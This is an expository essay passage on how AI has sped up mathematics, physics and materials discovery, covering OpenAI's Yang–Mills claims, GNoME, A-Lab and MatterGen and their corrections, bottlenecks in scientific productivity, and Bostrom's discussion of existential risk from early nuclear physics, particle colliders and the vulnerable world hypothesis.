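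On the same day, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper on the Navier–Stokes equations. They claim that a calm fluid can reach infinite speed without any outside force. That claim was less secure, because the proof depends on a numerical certificate that they had not released when Hindustan Times reported on the paper.

### What OpenAI claimed about the Standard Model

The Standard Model is physicists' theory of the known elementary particles and every known force except gravity. Its equations belong to a family called Yang–Mills theory. Physicists use approximations to get very accurate predictions from them, but nobody had proved that the exact equations define a consistent theory in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). Proving this, which mathematicians call existence, is half of another Millennium problem. The other half is proving that the theory has a mass gap, meaning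 that its lightest particle has a mass above zero.

On 26 October OpenAI announced an existence proof for several such theories, including "a unified completion of the Standard Model of particle physics", in the words quoted by Hindustan Times' *OpenAI announces three ‘major’ scientific discoveries in math, computer science and physics*. The claim was about mathematical consistency. It predicted no new particle, and it was no evidence that the theory describes nature. OpenAI gave the material to five physicists, who reported on their work in Douglas, Gross and colleagues' *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026). It covers three theories, which had reached very different stages of checking:

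| Theory | What it contains | State at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Yang–Mills theory | Force-carrying particles, no matter | Committee accepted the existence proof on 10 November; mass gap not proved |
| Quantum chromodynamics | Quarks and the gluons that bind them | Released on 25 November, marked as unassessed |
| SU(5) chiral gauge theory | A proposed unification of the three forces | Released on 25 November, marked as unassessed |

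Even for the accepted proof, the formal theorem that OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to show that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed, but also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier research the construction relies on.

*The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on a physics blog at Columbia University, argues that the proof does not settle even half of the prize problem. The official problem statement excludes "weak existence", an argument that a limiting theory exists without enough proof of its properties, and the post puts OpenAI's proof in that category. The committee's approval deserves some weight because one of its members, Arthur Jaffe, wrote the official statement with the physicist Edward Witten. But that approval does not award the prize, and the disagreement was still unresolved at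 the end of November.

The claim about the Standard Model is much weaker. According to a later post on the same blog, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, the SU(5) manuscript contains no Higgs field. In the Standard Model that field gives elementary particles their masses, so a theory without it can hardly be a completion of the model. According to the earlier post, the simplest SU(5) theory disagrees with experiment even with a Higgs field. The committee had confirmed only a result about pure Yang–Mills theory, which contains no matter.

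### How much faster is theory?

AI has clearly made some theoretical research much faster. In February, OpenAI was pleased with five probable solutions to problems that a good department might solve in a week. By the end of November, there were machine-checked proofs of two Millennium problems and of a disputed half of a third problem.

Counting published proofs does not give a reliable estimate of how often AI would solve a problem picked at random from the field, because companies choose which problems to attempt and rarely publish their failures. OpenAI, for example, aimed its model at the Millennium problems that it thought were still open, and by the end of November it claimed to have solved one fully and half of another.

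The Yang–Mills proof gives some support to the growth model's assumption that more thinking brings more discoveries. It builds on methods that the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports Witten's view that ten people like Balaban would have completed the proof by the 1990s. If so, the field had been short of capable people for thirty years, and AI made up for the shortage. But Witten sees no comparable work to build on for the mass gap, and he guesses that a proof is "pretty far off".

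The growth model measures productivity, however, and more theorems do not necessarily raise it. The Riemann hypothesis has no immediate practical applications, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. The Navier–Stokes result shows a limit of the idealized equations but does not affect pumps or aircraft, because real fluids consist of molecules and never reach infinite speed. Witten calls the Yang–Mills proof a very important milestone but doubts that it will change how physicists work, since their predictions already matched the data.

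Results about algorithms are more likely to matter outside mathematics. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is, roughly, the conjecture that any program for certain hard problems needs time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. In October OpenAI announced a disproof, and the computer scientists who proposed the hypothesis agreed to help examine it. If the disproof holds, faster methods exist for these problems in principle, but they may still be far too slow to use. But anyone who found a practical mathematical attack on encryption could use it immediately.

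Checking and explaining are now the slow part of most of this work. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the manuscripts "raw research data". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation committed $15 million to pay mathematicians to evaluate such research. Economists use the term "weak link" for a slow task that the rest of the work depends on, and human understanding is a weak link for mathematics as a science. The need for human understanding offers less protection against a harmful result, because if a proof contains a working method, people can run the method without knowing why it works.

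### Whether AI can replace a framework

Vishnu Jejjala, a physicist at the University of the Witwatersrand, objects in Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* that the models have so far answered questions people had already posed. In the Yang–Mills case, the theory was known, a strategy existed, and a computer could check the answer line by line. Quantum gravity, the attempt to reconcile quantum mechanics with Einstein's theory of gravity, has none of these advantages. Somebody first has to choose the right physical principles, which Jejjala considers a fundamentally different task from proving a theorem. Jonathan Shock of the University of Cape Town adds that physicists have not agreed on what a proof would have to show.

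Other researchers expect theory to stop being a bottleneck anyway. Kevin Goldstein, a colleague of Jejjala's, thinks the best mathematicians and theoretical physicists will probably be machines within five years. The results from 2026 partly support him. The disproof of the unit-distance conjecture went against Erdős's expectation and gave mathematicians something to build on, so it did more than fill in a known pattern. But it answered a question Erdős had already asked. None of the year's results introduced new principles that physicists adopted, though a year is a short time to look for them.

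Goldstein nevertheless considers a unified theory of quantum gravity highly unlikely in the near future, because the biggest obstacle is experimental. Experiments cannot come close to the energies at which the predictions of rival theories would differ.

A ruinous discovery, such as a dangerous compound or industrial process, could follow entirely from physics and chemistry that scientists already accept. Someone would still have to make the compound or build the process and test whether it works.

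## AI in materials science and chemistry

A new material starts as an idea about which atoms to combine and how to arrange them. Chemists work out whether the arrangement is stable, make a sample and measure its properties. A manufacturer then has to produce it in bulk and show customers that it lasts. *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) puts the traditional time for this whole process at 10 to 20 years. Lithium cobalt oxide, used in the first commercial lithium-ion batteries, took eleven years to go from John Goodenough's laboratory in 1980 to Sony's first sales in 1991.

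The times below are only rough, since a pigment and an aircraft alloy face very different tests:

| Stage | Usual time | What AI had changed by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate structure | Days to months for a good idea | Models propose millions of candidates |
| Stability calculation | Hours to days of computing per crystal | Models estimate the answer almost at once |
| Synthesis | Days to months, sometimes years | Software suggests recipes and robots try many a day |
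| Measurement | Hours to identify a compound, months to learn how it behaves | Robots do routine tests, but automatic identification makes mistakes |
| Scale-up | One to several years | AI tools still handle cost and manufacturing limits poorly |
| Qualification (proving that the product is safe, consistent and durable) | One to ten years | Better simulation may replace some tests, but many still need time |
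| Sale | Several more years to reach wide use | Customers still have to redesign products and factories |

AI has changed the first two stages far more than the others.

### GNoME and the 381,000 crystals

Whether a crystal is stable depends on what else its atoms could form. Suppose two elements, A and B, form the compounds A₃B and AB₃, each with an energy of −80 milli-electronvolts (meV) per atom. An equal mixture of the two contains as much A as B, so it competes with any compound AB. If AB has an energy of −90 meV per atom, it is stable by 10 meV, but at −70 it will tend to break up into the other two. Chemists call the lowest energies available across all compositions the convex hull, and a compound on the hull counts as stable. They usually calculate the energies with density functional theory, an approximation to quantum mechanics.

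In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) used GNoME, an AI system from Google DeepMind, to choose which crystals to test with a full stability calculation. They trained neural networks on about 69,000 materials, generated more than a billion candidates, largely by swapping elements in existing crystals, and ran the calculation on the most promising. They then used the results as training data for the next round. Over six rounds, the share of selected structures that the calculation confirmed as stable rose from under 6 per cent to over 80 per cent.

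GNoME found 2.2 million crystal structures that looked stable compared with those in earlier databases. Of these, 381,000 still looked stable when they were also compared with each other. The catalogue of stable crystals grew from 48,000 to 421,000.

These results are all computational. The 80 per cent figure measures how often a fast model agreed with a slower calculation, not how often a chemist could make the crystal. Merchant and colleagues found that other researchers had independently made 736 of the predicted structures, so the method can find real compounds. But 736 out of 381,000 is not a success rate, because nobody had tried to make most of the rest.

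Two experienced materials chemists, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), reviewed part of the catalogue in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. About 42,000 entries, or 11 per cent, contained highly radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium, which few manufacturers could use. They also picked ten entries at random and matched each one to a known structure, usually one with different elements. Ten is a small sample, but if fewer than about 74 per cent of the entries had such a match, ten out of ten would come up less than one time in twenty.

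A compound with a familiar structure and new elements can still be useful. Cheetham and Seshadri's more serious complaint was that many entries put very similar elements, such as two rare earths, in separate, regular positions. In a real crystal, those elements would almost certainly mix at random, often producing a variant of a known compound.

The cause is temperature. The calculations describe crystals at absolute zero, where disorder brings no advantage. At higher temperatures, nature favours the arrangement with the lowest free energy:

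F = E − TS

A material's free energy is its energy minus its temperature times its entropy, which grows with the number of ways to arrange the atoms. If two elements share a set of positions equally and at random, each shared position adds k ln 2 to the entropy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At 1,000 °C, that lowers the free energy by about 76 meV per shared position. If half the atoms sit in shared positions, disorder lowers the free energy by 38 meV per atom, and many predicted crystals are more stable than the alternatives by less than that.

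### A-Lab's new compounds

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) described A-Lab, a robot laboratory that could make predicted materials without human help. A group centred on Berkeley published it on the same day as the GNoME paper. A-Lab's software picks ingredients and a temperature by analogy with published recipes. Robots mix the powders, heat them in a furnace and record an X-ray diffraction pattern, which is used to identify the crystals in the sample. If the target makes up less than half of the product, another algorithm proposes a different recipe.

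A-Lab's team reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. Within months, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the X-ray data for these compounds and two more that A-Lab's staff had made by hand. They concluded that none of the 43 was new. About two-thirds were probably known compounds in which elements share positions in the crystal, which A-Lab's software had misidentified as the ordered crystals it was meant to find. This mistake is easy to make with X-rays, because elements with similar numbers of electrons scatter them similarly.

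Szymanski and colleagues conceded part of this in an *Author Correction* published in 2026. They wrote that by "new" they had meant new to A-Lab's prediction software, not necessarily new to science. They rechecked the patterns by hand, and outside reviewers assessed the work. The corrected count, which includes partly disordered versions of a target, is 36 compounds from 57 targets, with four more inconclusive. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, a review from February 2026, still gives the old count of 41 new compounds.

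A-Lab's achievement is still real after the correction, but it differs from the headline claim. The robots ran 353 recipes, about 21 a day, and made most of the compounds on their list, although only 30 per cent of the recipes worked. They could not tell whether a compound had already been discovered, so the laboratory still needs a chemist to check.

A-Lab's failures also show how much of the work consists of waiting for reactions. Eleven of the 17 missed targets involved reactions that were too slow, and A-Lab heated its samples for only four hours. When the researchers reground the failed samples by hand and heated them to higher temperatures, two more targets formed. Even at A-Lab's original pace, one such laboratory would need about 310 years to try to make each of the 381,000 GNoME crystals once. A hundred laboratories could do it in about three years, so money can ease this limit,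 but they would produce only a few grams of each crystal.

### How often a predicted compound forms

The most careful recent test comes from the University of Florida. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) chose 34 three-element compounds that large public databases (not GNoME's) listed as stable or nearly stable. They melted the ingredients together in an electric arc, heated some samples at 1,000 °C for a week, and compared the X-ray patterns with both ordered and disordered models.

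Only three of the 34 targets were previously unreported compounds that formed a predicted structure. A fourth, YCoSi₃, formed a previously unreported structure that differed from the predicted one by a calculated energy of 8 meV per atom. Ten targets formed disordered structures related to the predicted ones, and eleven separated into several other substances. Chemists had already published three more, but the team learned this only in a later, more thorough literature search.

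Di Gianluca and colleagues also review earlier tests, including work by groups led by Gautier, Narayan and Prein. The results vary enormously:

| Test | Compounds attempted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gautier and colleagues, one well-understood chemical family | 16 | 15 formed as predicted, all previously unreported |
| Narayan and colleagues, sulfides and selenides | 15 | None formed |
| Prein and colleagues, targets from databases | 16 | 7 formed, 6 of them already reported |
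| A-Lab, corrected count | 57 | 36 formed, including partly disordered versions |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues, targets from databases | 34 | 3 new compounds in a predicted structure |

The rows use different definitions of success, so averaging them would be misleading. The contrast between Gautier's group and the rest is still striking. Gautier's group kept to a single family of compounds, in which chemists already had a good sense of what tends to be stable, and calculated the competing compounds themselves. Di Gianluca and colleagues suggest that this may explain the result. If so, the big databases lack chemical judgement, which adding more candidates won't supply.

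Their own results may understate how many of the compounds can be made. Arc melting is quick and cheap, but some compounds that don't form that way might form by a slower method. Some of the failures also look avoidable. One existing model estimates the chance of disorder from the chemical formula alone, and it put that chance at 20 per cent or less for every target that formed a predicted structure. Filtering the databases with such a model would remove many hopeless candidates with very little effort.

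### Designing a material to order

GNoME screens candidate materials for stability, while generative design starts from the property an engineer wants. Microsoft's MatterGen, described in *A generative model for inorganic materials design* (2025), works somewhat like an image generator but produces crystal structures. For its laboratory test, the team asked for four levels of resistance to compression and generated 8,192 candidates for each. Filters for novelty and stability cut the total from almost 33,000 to 75. Experts chose four of those, and the laboratory managed to make one, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen. Its measured resistance to compression was close to the target.

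The compound came out disordered, however, and chemists had first made the disordered form in the early 1970s. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, found that it was in MatterGen's training data, so the model had in effect proposed an ordered version of a compound it was trained on. One sample is too few to judge a method by, and an old compound with the right stiffness could still be useful to an engineer. But Leeman and colleagues had found the same error in A-Lab's results two years before. According to *AI4X Roadmap* (2025), most generative models were still producing physically unrealistic structures in late 2025, even after training on very large datasets.

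Laboratory work is less of an obstacle in protein design. *Introductory Notes* (Manyika, 2026) describes how David Baker's group used generative models to design proteins that attach to a chosen target. The share that worked in experiments rose by orders of magnitude. Manyika runs research at Google, so he is not a neutral source, but he also admits that announcements about AI in science have included false claims and breakthroughs in simulation that failed in reality. Proteins have a large advantage over inorganic crystals. Models can train on decades of measured protein structures, and biologists can make many different proteins by the same standard methods, whereas each new ceramic or alloy may need its own recipe.

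### Robot laboratories in 2025 and 2026

By 2026 researchers broadly agreed that the bottleneck was making new materials, not predicting them. *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026) reports that theoretical prediction is orders of magnitude faster than laboratory synthesis. Much of the newer work therefore focuses on synthesis. In August, Berkeley Lab announced a model that predicts which compounds, including unwanted impurities, will form as a mixture heats up. According to Nordqvist (2026), in *AI model predicts how certain solid materials form in minutes*, the model takes minutes and could spare laboratories some trial and error.

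Companies are building successors to A-Lab. Radical AI, whose chief science officer, Gerbrand Ceder, helped lead A-Lab, says its laboratory can make and characterise more than 25 alloys a day. That figure counts all alloys, whether or not they are new or useful. Berkeley Lab is also leading a four-year, $10 million project to build an AI assistant for every step of materials research, from hypothesis to experiment.

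Robot laboratories have done well at improving known materials. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories* describes one line that can make and test an estimated 216 thin-film devices, initially organic solar cells, in a working day. Another system adjusted ten settings in the manufacture of perovskite solar cells and reached efficiencies above 23 per cent. In this kind of work, the target material is known in advance, each trial gives a clear number, and the next trial can start soon afterwards. Similar conditions let AI advance so fast in mathematics.

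### Scale-up, qualification and sale

After a laboratory makes a few grams of a new material, most of the work of bringing it to market remains. A furnace that heats a spoonful evenly may not heat a tonne evenly, and an ingredient that is cheap enough for a laboratory may be far too expensive for a factory. *A Survey of AI for Materials Science* (2025) lists cost, scalability, toxicity and manufacturability as constraints that AI tools still struggled to take into account. Customers then want proof that the thousandth batch behaves like the first. Engineers can speed up ageing with heat or heavy use, but they need some slow tests to check whether the fast ones are accurate.

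IO+'s *45 companies are collaborating on an AI network for new materials* (2026) reports a claim by the AI company CuspAI that it screened 300 trillion molecules for the Finnish chemical company Kemira and found twenty promising materials in six months, a job that would normally take years. A promising material has yet to be scaled up, however. The evidence would be much stronger if an outside laboratory confirmed the materials' performance and Kemira put one of them into production.

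Even perfect AI discovery tools would shorten only the first part of a new material's path to wide use. Suppose a material needs three years to reach a proven sample and twelve more to reach wide use. If AI cut the three years to three months, the total would fall by 18 per cent, from 15 years to 12¼. The number of materials reaching the market each year could rise much more if there were enough factories and test equipment, because a firm that finds proven samples twelve times as fast could have twelve times as many ready for scale-up.

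The years between a product's first sample and its wide use give governments and firms time to respond to any harm, but only if someone looks for it. Qualification mainly tests whether a product does its job, so one that slowly harms soil or the atmosphere could pass every test a customer thinks to run.

In medicine, the later stages are slower still, and the law requires many of them. Hassabis has said that designing a drug takes ten years and billions of dollars on average, and that AI might cut this to months or even weeks. The economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) quote him in their review *AI in Science*, but point out that experiments and clinical trials may hold back overall productivity for a long time, however good the designs become.

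### Whether AI has raised scientific output

The working paper *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by a doctoral student in economics at MIT, claimed to follow 1,018 scientists at a large American company that had given its teams an AI tool in random order. With the tool, the scientists supposedly discovered 44 per cent more materials, filed 39 per cent more patent applications and produced 17 per cent more product innovations. For about six months, the paper seemed to settle how much AI helps in an industrial laboratory.

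In May 2025 MIT said it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings, and asked for its removal from the public archive where it had appeared. Until then the paper had seemed persuasive. It reported that teams adopted AI in random order, which meant the gains could not simply reflect better teams adopting it first, and its results covered every stage from discovery to product. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two of MIT's best-known economists, had also praised it, though they later disowned it. Its figures therefore can't be used as evidence either way, and no study of similar design has replaced it.

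*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu, Li and Evans, 2026), the best large study of published research, used a language model to identify research that relied on AI among 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But the range of topics studied shrank by about 5 per cent, as researchers concentrated on areas with plentiful data. The study did not measure economic damage.

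The threefold difference surely overstates what AI does for a given scientist, since ambitious and well-funded researchers are more likely to adopt new tools. Papers are also a poor measure of discovery, since A-Lab's 41 compounds and MatterGen's one were both published as successes. The narrowing is modest, but it is evidence against the idea that AI only speeds up the same science. In Bostrom's comparison, scientists would draw more balls from the urn, but a larger share would come from the same part of it.

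Economists who review AI in science disagree mostly about whether it will change research at all within a decade. Agrawal and colleagues contrast two leading growth economists, Acemoglu and Charles Jones. Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.55 per cent in total over ten years, but he excludes effects on science because he thinks large ones are unlikely in that time. Jones has explored, as a thought experiment, what would happen if AI-driven innovation raised growth to 10 per cent a year, though his more recent work puts much more weight on bottlenecks.

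Agrawal and colleagues' own model divides research into choosing questions, having ideas, designing something to test, and testing it. The productivity of science is the product of the four:

ω = α · β · γ · δ

Taken literally, the model implies that a tenfold improvement in design (γ) makes science ten times as productive even if testing (δ) doesn't improve at all. In materials science, however, GNoME multiplied the stable candidates almost ninefold, but laboratories could not make and test nine times as many compounds as a result. Making and testing samples was the bottleneck, a possibility that Agrawal and colleagues allow for. They would regard a doubling of long-run growth from 2 to 4 per cent as transformational, though that is far short of a century of progress in a decade.

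### When the proposed molecule is a poison

Harmful chemistry must go through some of the same stages. In 2022, researchers at an American drug-discovery company showed that a model built to design medicines could instead propose large numbers of highly toxic molecules. They did this as a warning and made none of the molecules. The result alarmed many people because the model worked so quickly and its designers had barely thought about misuse.

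The predicted toxicity or stability of a proposed molecule may be wrong. Someone would still have to find a way to make the substance, obtain ingredients that governments often control, and handle it safely. Chemists have known about extremely poisonous compounds for generations, so the main obstacle is producing and handling them, and a longer list does not remove it.

However, this protection is weaker for weapons than for useful products. A battery maker has to meet a price, satisfy regulators and guarantee ten years of service, while someone who wants to do harm can skip all three. Meeting these requirements accounts for much of the delay between a discovery and its use in industry, so the 10 to 20 years that a new material usually takes would be a poor guide to how long a weapon would take.

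## Two dangers from early nuclear physics

A toxic molecule can kill many people, but the second step requires a discovery that could ruin a whole economy. Nuclear physics was the first science in which researchers seriously wondered whether they had made such a discovery. During the Second World War, some of them asked whether a single explosion might burn up the atmosphere. Bostrom later asked what would have happened if anybody could have made an atomic bomb at home.

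### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

An experiment that destroyed the world would complete the remaining steps at once, because running it would itself be the use of the discovery, and nobody would survive to respond or rebuild.

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American bomb project, realised that a nuclear explosion would create temperatures never before reached on Earth. Air is mostly nitrogen. If the heat made nitrogen nuclei fuse, and that fusion heated the surrounding air enough to make it fuse too, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Bostrom recounts that Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, took the idea seriously enough to notify his superior and order more calculations.

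Hans Bethe, another physicist on the project, estimated that the first bomb would produce too little heat and pressure for ignition. But according to Physics Today, the physicists could not rule it out because nobody had measured how readily the nuclei react. Shortly before the Trinity test of July 1945, the first nuclear explosion, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether ignition would happen, according to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

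Teller and two colleagues wrote up the argument a year after the test, in a report known as LA-602. They compared the energy fusion would produce in hot air with the energy the air would lose, because the reaction can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than the air loses it. Most of the loss comes from electrons, which give off radiation as they pass close to nuclei. Air is so transparent to this radiation that the energy escapes instead of heating the next layer of air.

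The three physicists chose the more dangerous assumption wherever they were unsure. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei fuse every time they collide hard enough. Even so, the calculated energy losses always exceeded the gains. The losses were thousands of times larger at lower temperatures, but the ratio fell as the air got hotter, reaching a minimum of about 1.6 at roughly a hundred billion degrees.

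No bomb could have heated enough air to that temperature. The fastest particles would escape from any ball of air less than about 57 metres in radius, taking their energy with them. Heating a ball of that size would have taken roughly a hundred million times as much energy as the Trinity bomb could have put into it. In a region that large, the escaping radiation would also pick up energy from the hot electrons, which would increase the losses. Later measurements suggest that nitrogen fuses at most half as readily as the report assumed, which would make the safety margin at least twice as wide.

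The ratio of 1.6 is a safety margin, and nobody at Los Alamos turned it into a probability. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly told an interviewer that the project had set a maximum acceptable chance of disaster, but there are reasons to doubt that account. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, calculations had shown that a nuclear bomb could not produce the necessary temperatures and conditions. LA-602 itself ends cautiously, concluding that the complexity of its argument and the shortage of experimental data made further work "highly desirable".

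### The Castle Bravo test

In 1954, nine years after Trinity, American weapons scientists badly miscalculated the power of the Castle Bravo test. They expected it to release the energy of about 6 million tonnes of TNT, and at most 8 million, but it released 15 million. Their estimate was too low because they had assumed that only one of the bomb's two forms of lithium would contribute to the explosion, and the other did too. Fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

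Bostrom thinks we can consider it lucky that the scientists made their mistake in the Castle Bravo calculation and not in the one about the atmosphere. The Castle Bravo calculation was more fragile, however, because it was a best estimate, which can easily miss in either direction, while LA-602 deliberately exaggerated the danger. But exaggerating the known quantities does not protect against a process that everybody has left out, and such an omission caused the Castle Bravo error. The yield was 2.5 times the prediction, and an error that large would have eliminated LA-602's narrowest margin, although only at temperatures that no bomb could produce.

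### Particle colliders and cosmic rays

Physicists faced the same kind of question again when they built large particle colliders, which smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, describe three ways in which people feared a collision might destroy the Earth:

- Empty space might not be in its lowest-energy state. A collision might tip it into a lower one, creating a bubble that expands at the speed of light and leaves nothing alive.
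- A collision might produce "strange matter", which contains a type of quark absent from ordinary matter. Under some theories, a clump of it could convert every nucleus it touches until it had converted the whole planet.
- A collision might create a tiny black hole that sinks into the Earth and grows.

The main reassurance comes from cosmic rays, fast particles from space. They have struck the Moon and the stars throughout their history, often with far more energy than any collider can reach, without destroying them.

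The comparison isn't exact. When a cosmic ray hits something at rest, the debris moves fast and may pass through matter without reacting. Two beams that meet head-on can leave slow debris, which has more time to do harm. Arnon Dar and colleagues addressed this in 1999 for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in the United States by considering cosmic rays that hit each other in open space. Any dangerous debris from these collisions would slow down and end up inside newly forming stars, which it would destroy. They used the number of stars astronomers see exploding to calculate that the risk was below two in a billion per year of operation.

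Five years after RHIC began running, Max Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a flaw in this kind of argument. People can only observe a universe in which their own planet has survived, so even if such disasters were common, the survivors would find an intact Earth and conclude that they were safe. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this with a model of when planets form and did not find a larger risk. Their upper limit was one in a trillion per year.

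One argument in *Don't Fear the Strangelet* has the same problem. It offers as reassurance the fact that none of the more than two thousand nuclear explosions since Trinity ignited the air, but if one had, nobody would be alive to make the argument. The essay's review of the physics is a better reason for confidence.

In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments that black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva would not endanger the Earth, each meant to hold if the previous ones failed. First, several theories imply that tiny black holes evaporate at once. Second, if they don't evaporate, those made by cosmic rays should keep an electric charge and so stop inside the Earth, which has survived them. Third, if they are both stable and uncharged, either they grow so slowly that the Earth would reach its natural end first, or they would already have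 destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Physicists have not published odds of a black-hole disaster at the LHC, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

Ord and colleagues object to taking such numbers at face value. A calculation gives the chance of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. Let X stand for the disaster and A for a sound argument. The chance we care about is then:

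P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

Suppose a safety report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, and there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument contains a serious flaw. Suppose also that if the argument is flawed, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes about one in a billion to the total risk, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the reported figure, and 99.9 per cent of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the reported figure had been 10⁻⁴⁰ instead, the total would hardly change.

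If anything, one in a thousand is too low an estimate of the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one and ten papers in every thousand if all papers got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. The 1999 argument for RHIC had about thirty steps. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 per cent, far larger than the risk the argument was meant to estimate.

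An argument can fail in three ways. The calculation can contain a mistake, as when NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another was written for metric ones. The model can leave something out, as at Castle Bravo. Or the underlying theory can be inadequate. Lord Kelvin underestimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years when he calculated it from the planet's heat, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay was keeping it warm. Proof checkers such as Lean could remove most mistakes in calculation, but they can't verify that a model includes every relevant reaction or that a theorem states what its author meant.

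Some critics object that this reasoning would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that a dropped pencil has no plausible way to do so, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to end the world. They also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there were a 90 per cent chance that they were wrong and readers should trust the report, the remaining 10 per cent chance that they were right would still raise the risk estimate from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

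The chance of disaster given a flaw is the least reliable number in the example. A flawed safety argument doesn't make an experiment dangerous, and at RHIC the correction lowered the estimate. If the chance of disaster given a flaw were one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the total would fall back to about one in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit that this chance is the hardest part to estimate, but they think a very low value needs its own argument. For instance, if society would accept up to a thousand expected deaths from running the LHC, and the chance of a flaw were only one in ten thousand, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They recommend several independent arguments, like those for the LHC, so that a single mistake can't undermine the whole case.

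Their reasoning is a good argument for more checking when billions of lives are at stake, but it is much weaker support for the claim that the second step is likely to hold. Even if each such experiment carried a one-in-a-million risk, a thousand of them would carry a total risk of only about 0.1 per cent.

### If anyone could make a bomb

Bostrom worries mainly about a discovery that works exactly as expected. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful), and none can be put back. The worry predates Bostrom. GreaterWrong's *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* quotes a 1945 speech in which Bertrand Russell asked the House of Lords whether a scientific society must destroy itself.

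In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" counterfactual, a bomb would need only a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass.

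Szilard would have had to keep this secret, but he couldn't have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. If the government closed physics departments, the dismissed physicists would wonder what it was hiding, and some would work it out. Foreign scientists would discover it independently. After the first few cities were destroyed, governments might try to confiscate all glass and batteries and enforce the ban with constant surveillance and summary executions. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, order collapses and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

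The aftermath provides an unusually direct mechanism for the fifth step. Survivors would remember the secret or eventually rediscover it, and they could make bombs again as soon as they had rebuilt enough industry to make sheet glass and electricity. Unlike recovery from an ordinary disaster, rebuilding would bring the danger back.

Bostrom's general claim, the vulnerable world hypothesis, is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He means a world in which:

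- states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from carrying out illegal acts
- no authority can reliably make states cooperate when vital interests are at stake
- people have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people or small groups are enough | Easy nukes |
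| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong reasons to use a devastating technology | A nuclear balance in which whoever strikes first survives |
| 2b | Very many people each gain by doing slight damage, which adds up to ruin | Global warming several times as severe as the real one |
| 0 | People use a technology that they reasonably think is worth it, but it carries a hidden risk | A collider that turns the Earth into strange matter |

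A type 1 technology can be less destructive and still ruinous if it is easier to use, or harder to use if it is more destructive. If one person in a million would destroy a city given the chance, a world of eight billion contains 8,000 such people. A weapon that any of them could make would therefore be ruinous even if each bomb destroyed only one city. If a small bomb instead took five semi-skilled people a year to make, most cities might survive.

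Igniting the atmosphere looks like type 0, but Bostrom hesitates to put it there. Suppose the physicists had found a 1 per cent chance of disaster and needed ten more years to settle it. They might have tested the bomb anyway because they feared Nazi Germany would get one first. A disaster would then have come from rivalry as much as bad luck, which is closer to type 2a.

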